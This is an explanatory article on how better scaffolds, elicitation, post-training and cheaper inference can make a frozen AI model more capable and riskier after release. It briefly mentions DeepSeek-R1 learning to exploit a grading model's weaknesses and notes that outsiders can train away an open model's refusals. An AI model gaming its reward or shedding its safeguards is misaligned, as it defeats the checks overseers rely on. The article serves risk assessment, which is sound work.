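# How Better Scaffolding and Algorithms Change the Risk from a Fixed AI Model

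## What a fixed model is, and why its danger may change

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers and a program for running them. Its developer can leave those numbers unchanged for years while programmers write better software around the model, users find better ways to prompt it, and computation gets cheaper. Since 2023, several researchers in AI governance have argued that these changes can make a model more dangerous after its release, even though nobody has altered the model itself. This matters because companies and governments do much of their safety testing before release and then rely on the result.

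### The parts of an AI system

The numbers are the model's *weights*. A language model is a network of many simple units, and each weight sets the strength of a connection between two of them. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. It starts with *pre-training*, in which the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, the developer shapes this model for use by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples (*fine-tuning*) or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones.

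*Inference* is the use of the model after training. A person types a request, called the *prompt*, and the model produces an answer one word or part of a word at a time. The weights don't change, but the amount of computation the model uses, called *inference compute*, can vary a great deal. The same model can answer at once, write pages of intermediate reasoning first, or produce a hundred answers from which a separate program picks one.

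People rarely use a model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. The software around a model is its *scaffold*, sometimes called a harness or a wrapper. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) defines it to include the standing instructions that precede the user's request, the tools the model can call, the method for returning a tool's output to the model, and the trimming of conversations that grow too long. An *agent* is a model with a scaffold that lets it take actions one after another.

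*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The techniques in the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompting the model to plan, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. The institute warns that testers who skip this work may seriously underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could get out of the same model.

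How people access a model also matters. A company that offers a *hosted* model keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send requests through an app or an API, which is an interface for other programs. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weight* model, and the company cannot recall the copies.

### One task, with and without a scaffold

Suppose an employee returns from a work trip with thirty receipts in three currencies and wants an expense claim. The claim should give each amount in pounds, leave out receipts older than the employer's sixty-day limit, and include a total.

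With a bare chatbot, the employee pastes in the text of the receipts and gets text back. The model's weights don't contain today's date or current exchange rates, so it has to guess when it applies the sixty-day rule or converts currencies. It generates the total the way it generates prose, a few digits at a time, and an error on the ninth receipt carries through to the end. The model makes only one pass and nothing checks the result, so the employee gets a claim that looks tidy but is wrong.

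The same weights now run in a scaffold whose standing instructions give the date. One tool opens the files in the receipts folder, another fetches exchange rates, and a third runs short programs. The scaffold works in a loop: the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's next input, and the model uses that result in its next output. The first program crashes because one receipt has a comma where the program expects a decimal point. The scaffold passes back the error message, and the model writes a corrected program. Before the end, the scaffold reminds the model to compare the list with the receipts. The model finds a duplicate, and the total is now right.

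The example is invented, but its failures are common. Guidelines from METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, class a missing date and an unchecked answer as "spurious" failures, because a small amount of extra training or scaffold work removes them and the same fix works for nearly every task. The guidelines treat doing arithmetic without code as a harder case, because a blunt correction can make the model worse at other tasks. Some failures, such as misreading a subtle clause in the employer's travel policy, have no obvious fix.

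The loop has weak points. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of models and scaffolds on agent tasks, found that models start almost all repairs themselves, so success often depends on whether the scaffold reports a failure in a form the model can use. Many of the remaining failures came at the end, when an agent treated its own check as proof that it had finished.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

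Discussions of fixed models run together three situations, and different kinds of progress can act in each.

A model is fixed, in the strict sense, when its weights no longer change, and most people use such a model through a company's service. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Conversations with users don't change the weights. When a chatbot recalls someone's name or answers a question about an uploaded file, the software has looked up the information and placed it in the prompt. The company may occasionally substitute a newly trained version, often with little notice to outsiders, and that version is a different fixed model. Between such updates, customers can still improve their prompts and, if they have API access, the whole scaffold.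 METR points out that even with strong guarantees against theft of the weights, it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. The company can monitor how people use the model, and can restrict or withdraw it.

A second situation arises when other people hold the weights, either because the company published them or because somebody stole them. Only the starting point is fixed then, since anyone with modest computing resources can fine-tune the model for a new purpose, train away its refusals, or teach it from the outputs of a stronger, later model. OpenAI tried to estimate how far this could go before it released an open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers trained the model for biology and hacking as an adversary might, and judged the added risk of release to be small. They noted that they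 might have underestimated the risk, because their training sets were limited in size and variety, and because an outsider could run further pre-training on the documents about weapons that the developer had filtered out.

People also call AI "fixed" when they mean that the training budget is fixed, for example by a rule that caps the computation any developer may use. The weights are not fixed in this case, because developers keep training new models, and better data or algorithms can make next year's model stronger than this year's on the same training budget. People often cite evidence about fixed budgets in arguments about released models, where most of it does not apply.

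| Kind of progress | Frozen weights behind a service | Weights that anyone can train | Fixed training budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts, tools and scaffolds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More or cheaper inference compute | Yes, as far as the service allows | Yes | Yes |
| Further training of existing weights | Only through the company, and the result is a new version | Yes, by anyone | Yes, within the budget |
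| Better methods of pre-training | No | Only where someone continues the pre-training | Yes |

Some services fall between the first two columns. They let a customer fine-tune a private copy of a hosted model without handing over the weights. This gives the customer some of the freedom of an open release, while the company can still monitor use and refuse requests.

### Where the idea came from

The idea entered the policy literature in July 2023 with *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on how governments might regulate the most capable models. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, partly because of "post-deployment enhancements", or changes made to a model after its first deployment. Their examples were fine-tuning, prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, tools such as calculators and search engines, automated searches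 for better prompts, and larger programs with a model as one component. They compared the model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with her tools. Better tools can make the combination of model and tools more capable, even if the model is largely unchanged. They added that most of the tools then in use had been designed for people, and that progress might quicken once companies built tools for models.

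*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023) widened the category to *post-training enhancements*, meaning any technique that improves a model after pre-training. This includes the developer's own work before release, so the July paper's post-deployment enhancements are a subset. Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. They also proposed a common measure of the gains, expressed in training computation. They explained that scaffolds help because a language model takes in one string of text and puts out another, which is poorly suited to tasks that have several parts, need trial and error, or depend on remembering what happened earlier.

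Of the five types, better fine-tuning data works only by changing the weights, and several of the tool-using systems in the survey also needed some fine-tuning. The 2023 evidence therefore covers both frozen weights and weights that were trained further, and anyone who wants to know about a strictly frozen model has to separate the two.

METR's March 2024 guidelines turned the idea into a testing procedure. Evaluators following it aim for a score that represents what the model could do after a plausible amount of later enhancement, rather than what it can do now. METR described its recommendations as reasoned guesses that it had not yet checked by experiment.

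### The argument in four premises

Put together, these writings suggest an argument that none of them sets out in quite this form:

1. What a model can do depends on the system around it.
2. That system keeps improving while the weights stay the same.
3. The improvements reach people or settings where harm is possible.
4. Defences do not improve as fast.

Therefore an assessment made at release understates the danger the model will pose later.

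A model's abilities depend on the scaffold around it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 68% of software-repair tasks with one scaffold and 34% with another. The scaffold can also affect a model's conduct. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a test of compliance with banking rules, one model handled 93.6% of 156 cases correctly when the scaffold included a reviewer, and 82.1% when the model could reach the bank's policy only by searching for it. Another model in the same test showed no significant difference between scaffolds.

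Such comparisons concern a single moment. The second premise is that next year's best scaffold will be better than today's and will work with weights already in circulation. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes numerous cases in which people have brought out a model's hidden capabilities, sometimes long after its release. Davidson and colleagues observed that newer techniques often build on or replace older ones, and expected that a model such as GPT-4 or Llama 2 might become significantly more capable in certain areas with only minor changes.

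The argument needs a premise about reach because a better scaffold that never leaves a laboratory harms nobody outside it. Few can afford to train a leading model, but using one is cheap, so Anderljung and colleagues inferred that far more people have the means to misuse such a model than to build it. Weights can also spread further than their owner intended. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. The risk depends on what a model is connected to as well as on who uses it. If an agent has access to a company's bank account, its error can cause a wrong payment, whereas a chatbot's error would produce only a wrong sentence. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent, built by connecting GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, that could plan and run chemical syntheses.

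The premise about defences is needed because greater capability does not by itself mean greater risk. Defences include the refusals trained into a model, the filters and monitoring around it, and protections independent of the model, such as patched software or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. All of these can improve too, some with the help of AI. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that an individual model may become less risky as society gets better at managing AI, and they counted a capability as dangerous only if it adds to what people could already do without the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether cyberattackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

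The conclusion gives the direction of the error in a release assessment but not its size. It also assumes that the assessors did not allow enough for later improvement, which some safety policies now try to do. It challenges the assumption that an evaluation of a frozen model stays valid until the next version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative states this assumption plainly while raising concerns about a different problem, models whose weights change during use. If the four premises hold, such an evaluation no longer describes what people can do with the weights, though it may still describe the weights themselves correctly.

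## How scaffolds and tools get more from the same weights

A model's weights determine how it responds to a given input, but programmers can use the scaffold to change which input it receives, what happens to its output, and how many times it runs. Each common technique fixes a particular kind of failure.

### What the model sees and what it can use

Many failures happen because the model never sees the fact it needs, and a scaffold can repair this by choosing better material for the prompt. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, give a clear case. Their test system answered questions by searching a collection of passages twice. For a question that turned on the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original scaffold simply restated the question as its second search query, and in 128 attempts it never retrieved the passage about the producer, George Litto. A revised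 scaffold built the second query from what the first search had found. It retrieved the passage in 125 of 128 attempts, and the same small model answered correctly in 122. (Whether such changes let a model solve new tasks, or only make its successes more frequent, bears on whether a fixed model has a ceiling.)

Tools let a model look up, calculate or change things when it can't do so by producing text alone. But when a scaffold offers dozens of tools, weaker models tend to pick the wrong one, or call the right one with malformed inputs. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model, on finding anomalies in sensor readings. The model scored 5.0% with more than forty tools. It scored 99.4% with an improved scaffold that offered seven tools, replaced the standard database query with one that didn't overload the model's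 context, and stated the database's naming rules in the prompt.

On long tasks, an agent may forget an early instruction or repeat an action that has already failed, because a model can take in only so much text at once and often makes poor use of what it does take in. The usual fix is to let the agent write notes to a file and read them back later. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions and reward players for using few actions compared with a human. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 points over 25 games when it could not update its notes, 59.3 when it could, and 77.5 when it could also write its own tools and reusable instructions. For GPT-5.6 Terra, notes added less than five points and the tools and instructions another twelve, so the value of each fix depends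 on the model as well as the task.

### Checks, copies and votes

A model can explain the rules of chess and still play an illegal move. In one chess competition between AI models, illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ordinary code is good at catching such errors. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the model write its own checking program and revise it each time the game reported a mistake. During play, the model proposed a move, the program tested it, and if the move was illegal, the scaffold prompted the model again with a warning. The programs eliminated illegal moves in all 145 games tested. With this help, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games.

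Lou and colleagues also tested an extreme version of the method, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote complete programs for playing 16 single-player games. The programs ran without calling a model, so the weights were used only to write them. Their average score was 0.870, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting.

Splitting a long task among several agents, which may all be copies of one model, reduces clutter because each agent sees only its own part. It doesn't always help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, keeping prompts, tools and computation equal. On financial analysis, which divides naturally into parts, the best team performed 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a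 single agent, by as much as 70.0%. Agents lose information when they pass messages to each other, and coordination uses computation that a single agent would spend on the task. Teams also amplified errors, by a factor of 17.2 when they had no central check and 4.4 when a coordinating agent reviewed the work.

Sampling several answers and selecting one corrects random errors on steps the model usually gets right. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task into very small steps and used this method on each one. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model received the current position, the previous move and a general strategy, and had to return a single move. The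 scaffold repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

The arithmetic explains why this works. Let *p* be the chance that the model gets a step right, and *k* the lead an answer needs to win. If only one wrong answer is in contention, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

Without voting, a model that errs once in a thousand calls would make its first mistake after about a thousand moves on average. Requiring a three-vote lead before accepting a move cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, and raises the chance of completing the whole puzzle without a mistake to about 99.9%. In the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, completed every move correctly.

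The formula depends on conditions that many tasks don't meet. The model must be right more often than wrong on each step, and its errors must be largely independent, since a mistake the model makes consistently will win the vote. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted answers often coincided with repeated errors, so their scaffold discarded them. They also gave the model the strategy, so the experiment tested whether a model can carry out a plan reliably, not whether it can devise one.

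Voting also helps little when correct answers can differ, as two working programs usually do. The scaffold then needs another way to choose, such as having the model judge its own attempts. Wang and colleagues tried this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands to a computer. Three models averaged 68.2% with a single attempt and 72.3% when each picked the attempt it judged best out of five. In a parallel experiment that used the benchmark's tests to choose, the average rose from 67.6% to 82.0%. The models had produced many correct solutions that they could not identify, so a user gets the larger gain only where a reliable test exists.

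### A small model on a budget task

Yang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied how far such repairs can close the gap between a small model and a leading one. In one of their tasks, taken from routine office work, an agent has to process a company's equipment requests so that every department ends up within its budget, including an emergency reserve. It must tell each manager the total cost of the request. If a department is still over budget, the agent must apply the company's reduction policy and record which items it removed.

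Both models began with the same generic scaffold, which gave them a short prompt and a broad set of tools and left the planning to them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the frontier model, scored 97.3%, while Gemma 4 26B scored 75.0%. Gemma had trouble working out the procedure and calling the right tools, and it could get stuck in loops.

The improved scaffold replaced the short prompt with a step-by-step plan. It removed tools that the job didn't need, which left fewer ways to go wrong. It also added a small program that checked each message before the agent sent it. If the agent had already sent an identical message to the same person, the program blocked the new one and prompted the model to move on to the next step or finish. Gemma's score rose to 98.3%. Its cost per run fell from 3.9 cents to 1.7 cents, compared with 21.9 cents for the frontier model.

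The one-point lead over the frontier model is less than one task in a test set of sixty, so it is safer to treat the two as equal. Gemini also used the generic scaffold throughout. The result shows that a scaffold can make up for a small model's weaknesses on this task, but it does not show how much a tailored scaffold would help a stronger model on harder work.

The full study covered seven tasks, including payroll audits, stock alerts, website testing and reorganising computer code. Yang and colleagues tried three small models on each task, giving 21 task-model pairs, and measured the results on examples they had not used to develop the scaffolds. Adapted scaffolds significantly improved 16 of the 21 pairs, and seven closed the gap with the frontier model. The frontier model averaged 89.7% across the seven tasks.

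| Small model | Average score, generic scaffold | Average score, adapted scaffold | Share of the frontier model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 31.4% | 80.2% | 89% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 26.9% | 74.8% | 83% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.5% | 25.0% | 28% |

Most of the successful scaffolds worked by simple means. Of the successful scaffolds, 86% added information or instructions to the prompt, and 43% added a new tool. None succeeded by splitting work among sub-agents, perhaps because small models are poor at managing them.

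The gains were larger for repetitive tasks. A scaffold can carry a plan or a warning only if it applies to many cases. To test this, Yang and colleagues made versions of two tasks with more or fewer distinct workflows. Scores with adapted scaffolds fell from 89.1% in the most uniform version to 68.0% in the most varied.

The gains were also larger for small models with stronger base ability. Gemma gained 48.8 points on average and Ministral 15.5. Ministral scored zero on two of the tasks both before and after. Three models are weak evidence for a general rule, but a plausible explanation is that a scaffold can take over planning and checking, while the model still has to read a web page or write working code. The models also failed in different ways, and Yang and colleagues concluded that a developer needs to adapt the scaffold for each one.

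### Automated search for scaffolds

Nobody wrote the budget scaffold by hand. A program built around Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived at it after 23 rounds of trial and revision. *CoTrace* (2026) traces this kind of automation from searches for better prompts in 2022, through programs that tune a whole sequence of model calls, to searches over the code of complete agents from 2024. (*CoTrace* itself goes on to train the model together with its scaffold, so its weights are no longer fixed.)

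Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, state the aim as an optimisation problem. Call the model *M* and the scaffold *H*. The search tries to

maximise over *H*: E[ *r*(*τ*, *x*) ], with *M* held fixed

Here *x* is a task, *τ* is the record of everything the model and scaffold do when they attempt it, and *r* is the resulting score. E is the average over tasks and the randomness in the model's answers. Ordinary training raises the same kind of average by changing the weights inside *M* instead.

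Meta-Harness starts its search with a few existing scaffolds, runs each on a set of practice tasks, and saves the code, scores and a full log of every run in a folder. A coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, reads through the folder, looks for the causes of failures and writes a new scaffold. The system tests the new scaffold on the same tasks, adds the results to the folder and repeats the process. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. The search depends heavily on the full logs. In a text-classification experiment, the median scaffold scored 50.0% when the agent could read them and about 35% when it saw only scores, whether or not it also saw summaries.

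For example, in one logged search on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, the starting scaffold scored 64.4%. The first two revisions each fixed a suspected bug and also rewrote the prompt, and the scores fell to 58.9% and 57.8%. In the third round, the coding agent noted that both failed revisions used the new prompt. That prompt told the model to clean up after itself, and the model was deleting files it still needed. Restoring the old prompt brought the score back to 63.3%. Three more changes to the scaffold's logic also lowered the score.

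In the seventh round, the coding agent kept the existing logic and added a step before the first call to the model. The scaffold now ran one command to list the files, programming languages and other software on the computer, and put the list in the prompt. Agents had been spending their first two to four turns finding this out. The addition took about 80 lines of code, and the new scaffold outperformed every earlier version in the search.

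On this benchmark, Meta-Harness reached 76.4% with Opus 4.6, second among the published scaffolds for that model, behind a hand-built one at 81.8%. But Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for the scaffold and to test it, so it may be partly fitted to those tasks. Their other experiments tested scaffolds on material that the search had not used. A scaffold found for text classification averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, against 70.2% for a leading hand-designed one. Another, which picks solved problems as examples for a new mathematics problem, raised the scores of five models by an average of 4.7 points, although the search had used only one of those models.

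Wang and colleagues doubt that much of the reported progress comes from better scaffolds, because a search for one makes many attempts at the same tasks, and repeated attempts raise scores anyway. They gave a different search method and plain repeated sampling the same number of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Repeated sampling scored higher, with 72.3% against 67.4% without the benchmark's tests and 82.0% against 69.7% with them. When they developed scaffolds on one set of tasks and measured them on another, the average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after development.

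This objection is serious for results measured on the practice tasks themselves, but weaker against the held-out gains that Lee and Yang and their colleagues found. Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little room for a better scaffold to help, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. But in their ARC-AGI-3 experiment, agents revised their scaffolds as they played, which raised scores by about 80% over repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold. Other searches have also done better on Terminal-Bench. *AutoSaddler* (2026), which selects changes for how well they carry over to other tasks, gained 10.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 9.0 and 9.6 points on two other agent benchmarks.

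Automation matters for the argument's second premise, that the system around a fixed model keeps improving. While people wrote scaffolds by hand, a released model improved only as fast as engineers studied its failures, and older or cheaper models might get little of their attention. Yang and colleagues capped each search at $20, and the savings from using a small model repaid the search's cost after 13 runs on average. A model may not need outside help to improve its scaffold. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a single frozen model rewrote its own scaffold, which helped in some environments but made little difference in others.

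Newer models can also get more from an older model by improving its scaffold. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) asked successive models to improve a simple scaffold for a target model whose weights stayed fixed, then scored the result on hidden test questions about documents. They measured how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score each model closed. Across five GPT releases, this share rose with every release, from 3% to 49%. Across five Claude Opus releases, it ranged from 37% to 59% without rising steadily.

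The starting scaffolds in that test were deliberately crude, so they were easy to improve. On Terminal-Bench, the best result was only 29%. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved, so it has a short track record. People still have to supply the practice tasks and a way to score them. The search also slows down when tests are expensive or their results are noisy.

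## Algorithmic progress that reaches a model already trained

A better scaffold does not change a model's weights. Much of the research called "algorithmic progress" instead improves training, and only part of that research can help a model that already exists.

### Progress for new models and progress for old ones

Researchers keep finding ways to pre-train a model of a given ability with less computation, through better network designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods. Suppose these savings multiply the value of each unit of computation by *g* every year. After *t* years, a developer with a fixed training budget *C* can train a model that would once have needed a budget of

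*C* × *g*ᵗ

If *g* = 3, a value chosen only for illustration, three years of progress have the same effect as multiplying the training budget by 27. Only new training runs benefit, so estimates of yearly progress in training efficiency apply to a fixed training budget, not to fixed weights.

Other methods train a finished model further. In *instruction tuning*, the model trains on examples of requests and good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks, and a program reinforces the behavior that scored well. In *distillation*, it trains on the outputs of a stronger model. All three change the weights, whereas cheaper inference helps even a model whose weights stay fixed.

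Progress in pre-training can also improve an older model indirectly, through distillation. Better training methods produce a stronger new model, which can then generate examples for training the older one.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is built to continue text, and it often fails a test because it doesn't answer in the required form. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four small open-weight models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the base models averaged 8.5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Across seven tests of mathematics, science, coding, tool use, writing and health advice, their weighted average was 7.5%. It rose to 18.1% when the prompt used a plainer format and included a few worked examples. The developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%, so better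 prompting alone closed about a quarter of the gap, and closing the rest took further training.

Such large gains may occur because post-training mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares the process to a Formula 1 season, in which a team keeps the same chassis and engine but gets much faster by changing the aerodynamics. Its example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions that shared most of their pre-training. One objection is that researchers have improved a model's mathematics by fine-tuning it on as many as 14 million examples, which seems more like teaching new skills than bringing out existing ones. The essay argues that most of the gain comes from the early examples, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems achieves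 more. It accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know whether a given skill is new to the model.

### Reasoning training

The best-documented case of a large gain from an already trained model dates from January 2025, a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained V3's base version to reason without giving it human-written solutions to copy.

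The method needs only questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a numerical result or coding problems with tests. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with its reasoning first. A program scored them for correctness and for following the required format. The training algorithm then compared each answer's score *r* with the rest of its group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

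Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and scores depend only on correctness, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. Guo and colleagues suggest that V3's base model did because its pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code.

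Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million answers. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor. Some of the early gain may have come from learning the answer format, as with the small base models, but that is unlikely to explain most of the 62-point rise. As training went on, the model also wrote longer and longer answers and began to check its own work and try other approaches, though nobody had given it examples of this.

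The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. Further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning turned it into DeepSeek-R1. These rounds raised its score for following instructions from 46.6% to 83.3%. They hardly changed its AIME score, which ended at 79.8%, or its score on short factual questions, which stayed at about 30%.

Reinforcement learning helped less where checking was slow or unreliable. Software engineering tests took so long that DeepSeek made little use of the method there, and R1 was not much better than V3 at such work. No program can reliably score writing. When a second model scored it, long training taught R1 to exploit that model's weaknesses, so DeepSeek used this kind of reward only briefly.

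Reasoning training soon became a standard part of building leading models. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training. R1 couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, but its successor DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can work for hours as an agent and can post-train other models.

DeepSeek also trained smaller existing models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, on reasoning written by R1. The resulting models outperformed the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. DeepSeek thus made Llama models better at reasoning after Meta had released them, using a model that didn't exist when the weights came out.

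### How much of the gain is longer thinking?

A reasoning model scores higher partly because it has learned to reason better, and partly because it writes much more before it answers. Training is a one-time cost, but the user pays for the extra text every time.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the gains due to training from those due to longer thinking. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier Claude model that he took to be its starting point. When he plotted the reasoning model's scores against the length of its output, he found a roughly straight line, where each equal gain in score required multiplying the length by about the same factor. The earlier model fell slightly below the line. Ord attributed that gap to training, since it is the improvement at equal length,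 and the rest of the gains to longer thinking.

| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first test, the reasoning model's longest answers were about 30 times as long as the earlier model's and cost about 30 times as much. The research group Epoch AI had used the same data to estimate that training and longer thinking each accounted for about half the gain. It measured the effect of training by turning off the reasoning model's thinking mode. Ord points out that even with thinking off, the model wrote about twice as much as the earlier model, so some of the gain Epoch attributed to training came from longer answers.

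The calculation uses one pair of models from one company, and outsiders can't confirm that the later model was built from the earlier one. The 92% figure also depends on drawing a straight line close to the limits of the scale, though Ord found that longer thinking still had the larger share when a curve was used. DeepSeek's training record also suggests that longer thinking helps, since answer length and accuracy both jumped when its researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer late in training.

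The earlier Claude model would not have gained 45 points if a user had simply let it write 30 times as much, because reasoning training taught its successor to use the extra length. The gain required both the training and the longer answers. For a released model, the largest gains are therefore open to someone who can retrain the weights and also pay for long answers.

One answer to Ord is that a developer can train the results of long thinking back into the weights. The model thinks at length about many problems, a program keeps the correct solutions, and the developer fine-tunes the same model or another on them. DeepSeek did this at one stage of building R1 and again when it trained smaller models. But the smaller models also learned to write out long reasoning. Their reasoning takes less compute because they are smaller, but this does not show that a model can do without it. The performance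 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched off is better evidence that some of the benefit stays in the weights, though on Ord's figures that part is small.

A different objection, made in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, is that models use more computation partly because they now take on bigger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them. If a model uses ten times the computation on a job that would take a person ten times as long, its cost relative to human labour hasn't changed. The author suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but illustrates the point with invented data and accepts that some advances, such as those in olympiad mathematics, probably depended on spending more per task. The objection hardly applies to Ord's own comparison, because both models answered the same questions.

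### Cheaper inference

Whatever its share of the gain, longer thinking costs money, and so do repeated attempts. When the price of running a model falls, the same weights can do more for the same budget. Suppose one attempt at a task costs $10 and succeeds 1% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

A budget of $100 buys ten attempts at $10 each and a 10% chance of success. If the price per attempt falls to $1 and the model is unchanged, the same budget buys a hundred attempts and a 63% chance. At 10 cents per attempt, it buys a thousand, and success is almost certain.

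The attempts must be largely independent, as with voting, and the user must be able to recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer usually can, because the attack either works or fails.

It is unclear how fast prices fall. *Scaling inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, remarks in passing that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year at a time when OpenAI's o3 model could cost around $3,000 per task at its highest setting. At that rate, the same task would cost $30 two years later, and falling prices would offset the 30-fold cost of long thinking in Ord's example in about eighteen months. But a passing remark is weak evidence, and such figures can refer to either of two prices. The price of running one particular model falls with better chips and more efficient software, and only this decline helps a fixed model. The price of reaching a particular score falls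 faster, because people can also switch to a newer, smaller model that does equally well.

### Agents that do the post-training

Reinforcement learning and distillation used to need a skilled team, which limited how many people could improve a set of published weights. *PostTrainBench* tests whether an AI agent can do the work instead. Rank and colleagues give the agent one of four small base models, one of seven tests to improve its score on, internet access and ten hours on a single high-end chip, but no training data or starter code. The agent may not train on the test questions or substitute another model. A separate AI model checks for violations, and a run that breaks the rules gets only the base model's score.

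In one run, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 further trained Google's Gemma-3-4B, which had solved none of 20 sample problems from a test of writing short Python functions. The agent found training data online and wrote a filter to remove anything resembling the test questions. Its first attempt at training, on about 203,000 examples, timed out at 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, supplied a missing configuration file, and later trained again on 30,000. The final model solved 37.3% of 150 problems. The run took nine hours and twenty minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for Claude, plus up to about $30 for the chip.

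The best scores have risen quickly. Rank and colleagues reported a top score of 23.2% in March 2026, and the paper's later abstract gives 27.9%. *TrainExplorer*, published in November 2026, lists several higher scores.

| Agent's model and scaffold | Weighted average after post-training | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No agent (base models) | 7.5% | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 9.9% | Rank and colleagues |
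| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 17.1% | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 23.2% | Rank and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2, Claude Code | 31.7% | *TrainExplorer* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 36.2% | *TrainExplorer* |
| GLM-5.2, TrainExplorer | 39.0% | *TrainExplorer* |
| No agent (developers' own versions) | 51.1% | Rank and colleagues |

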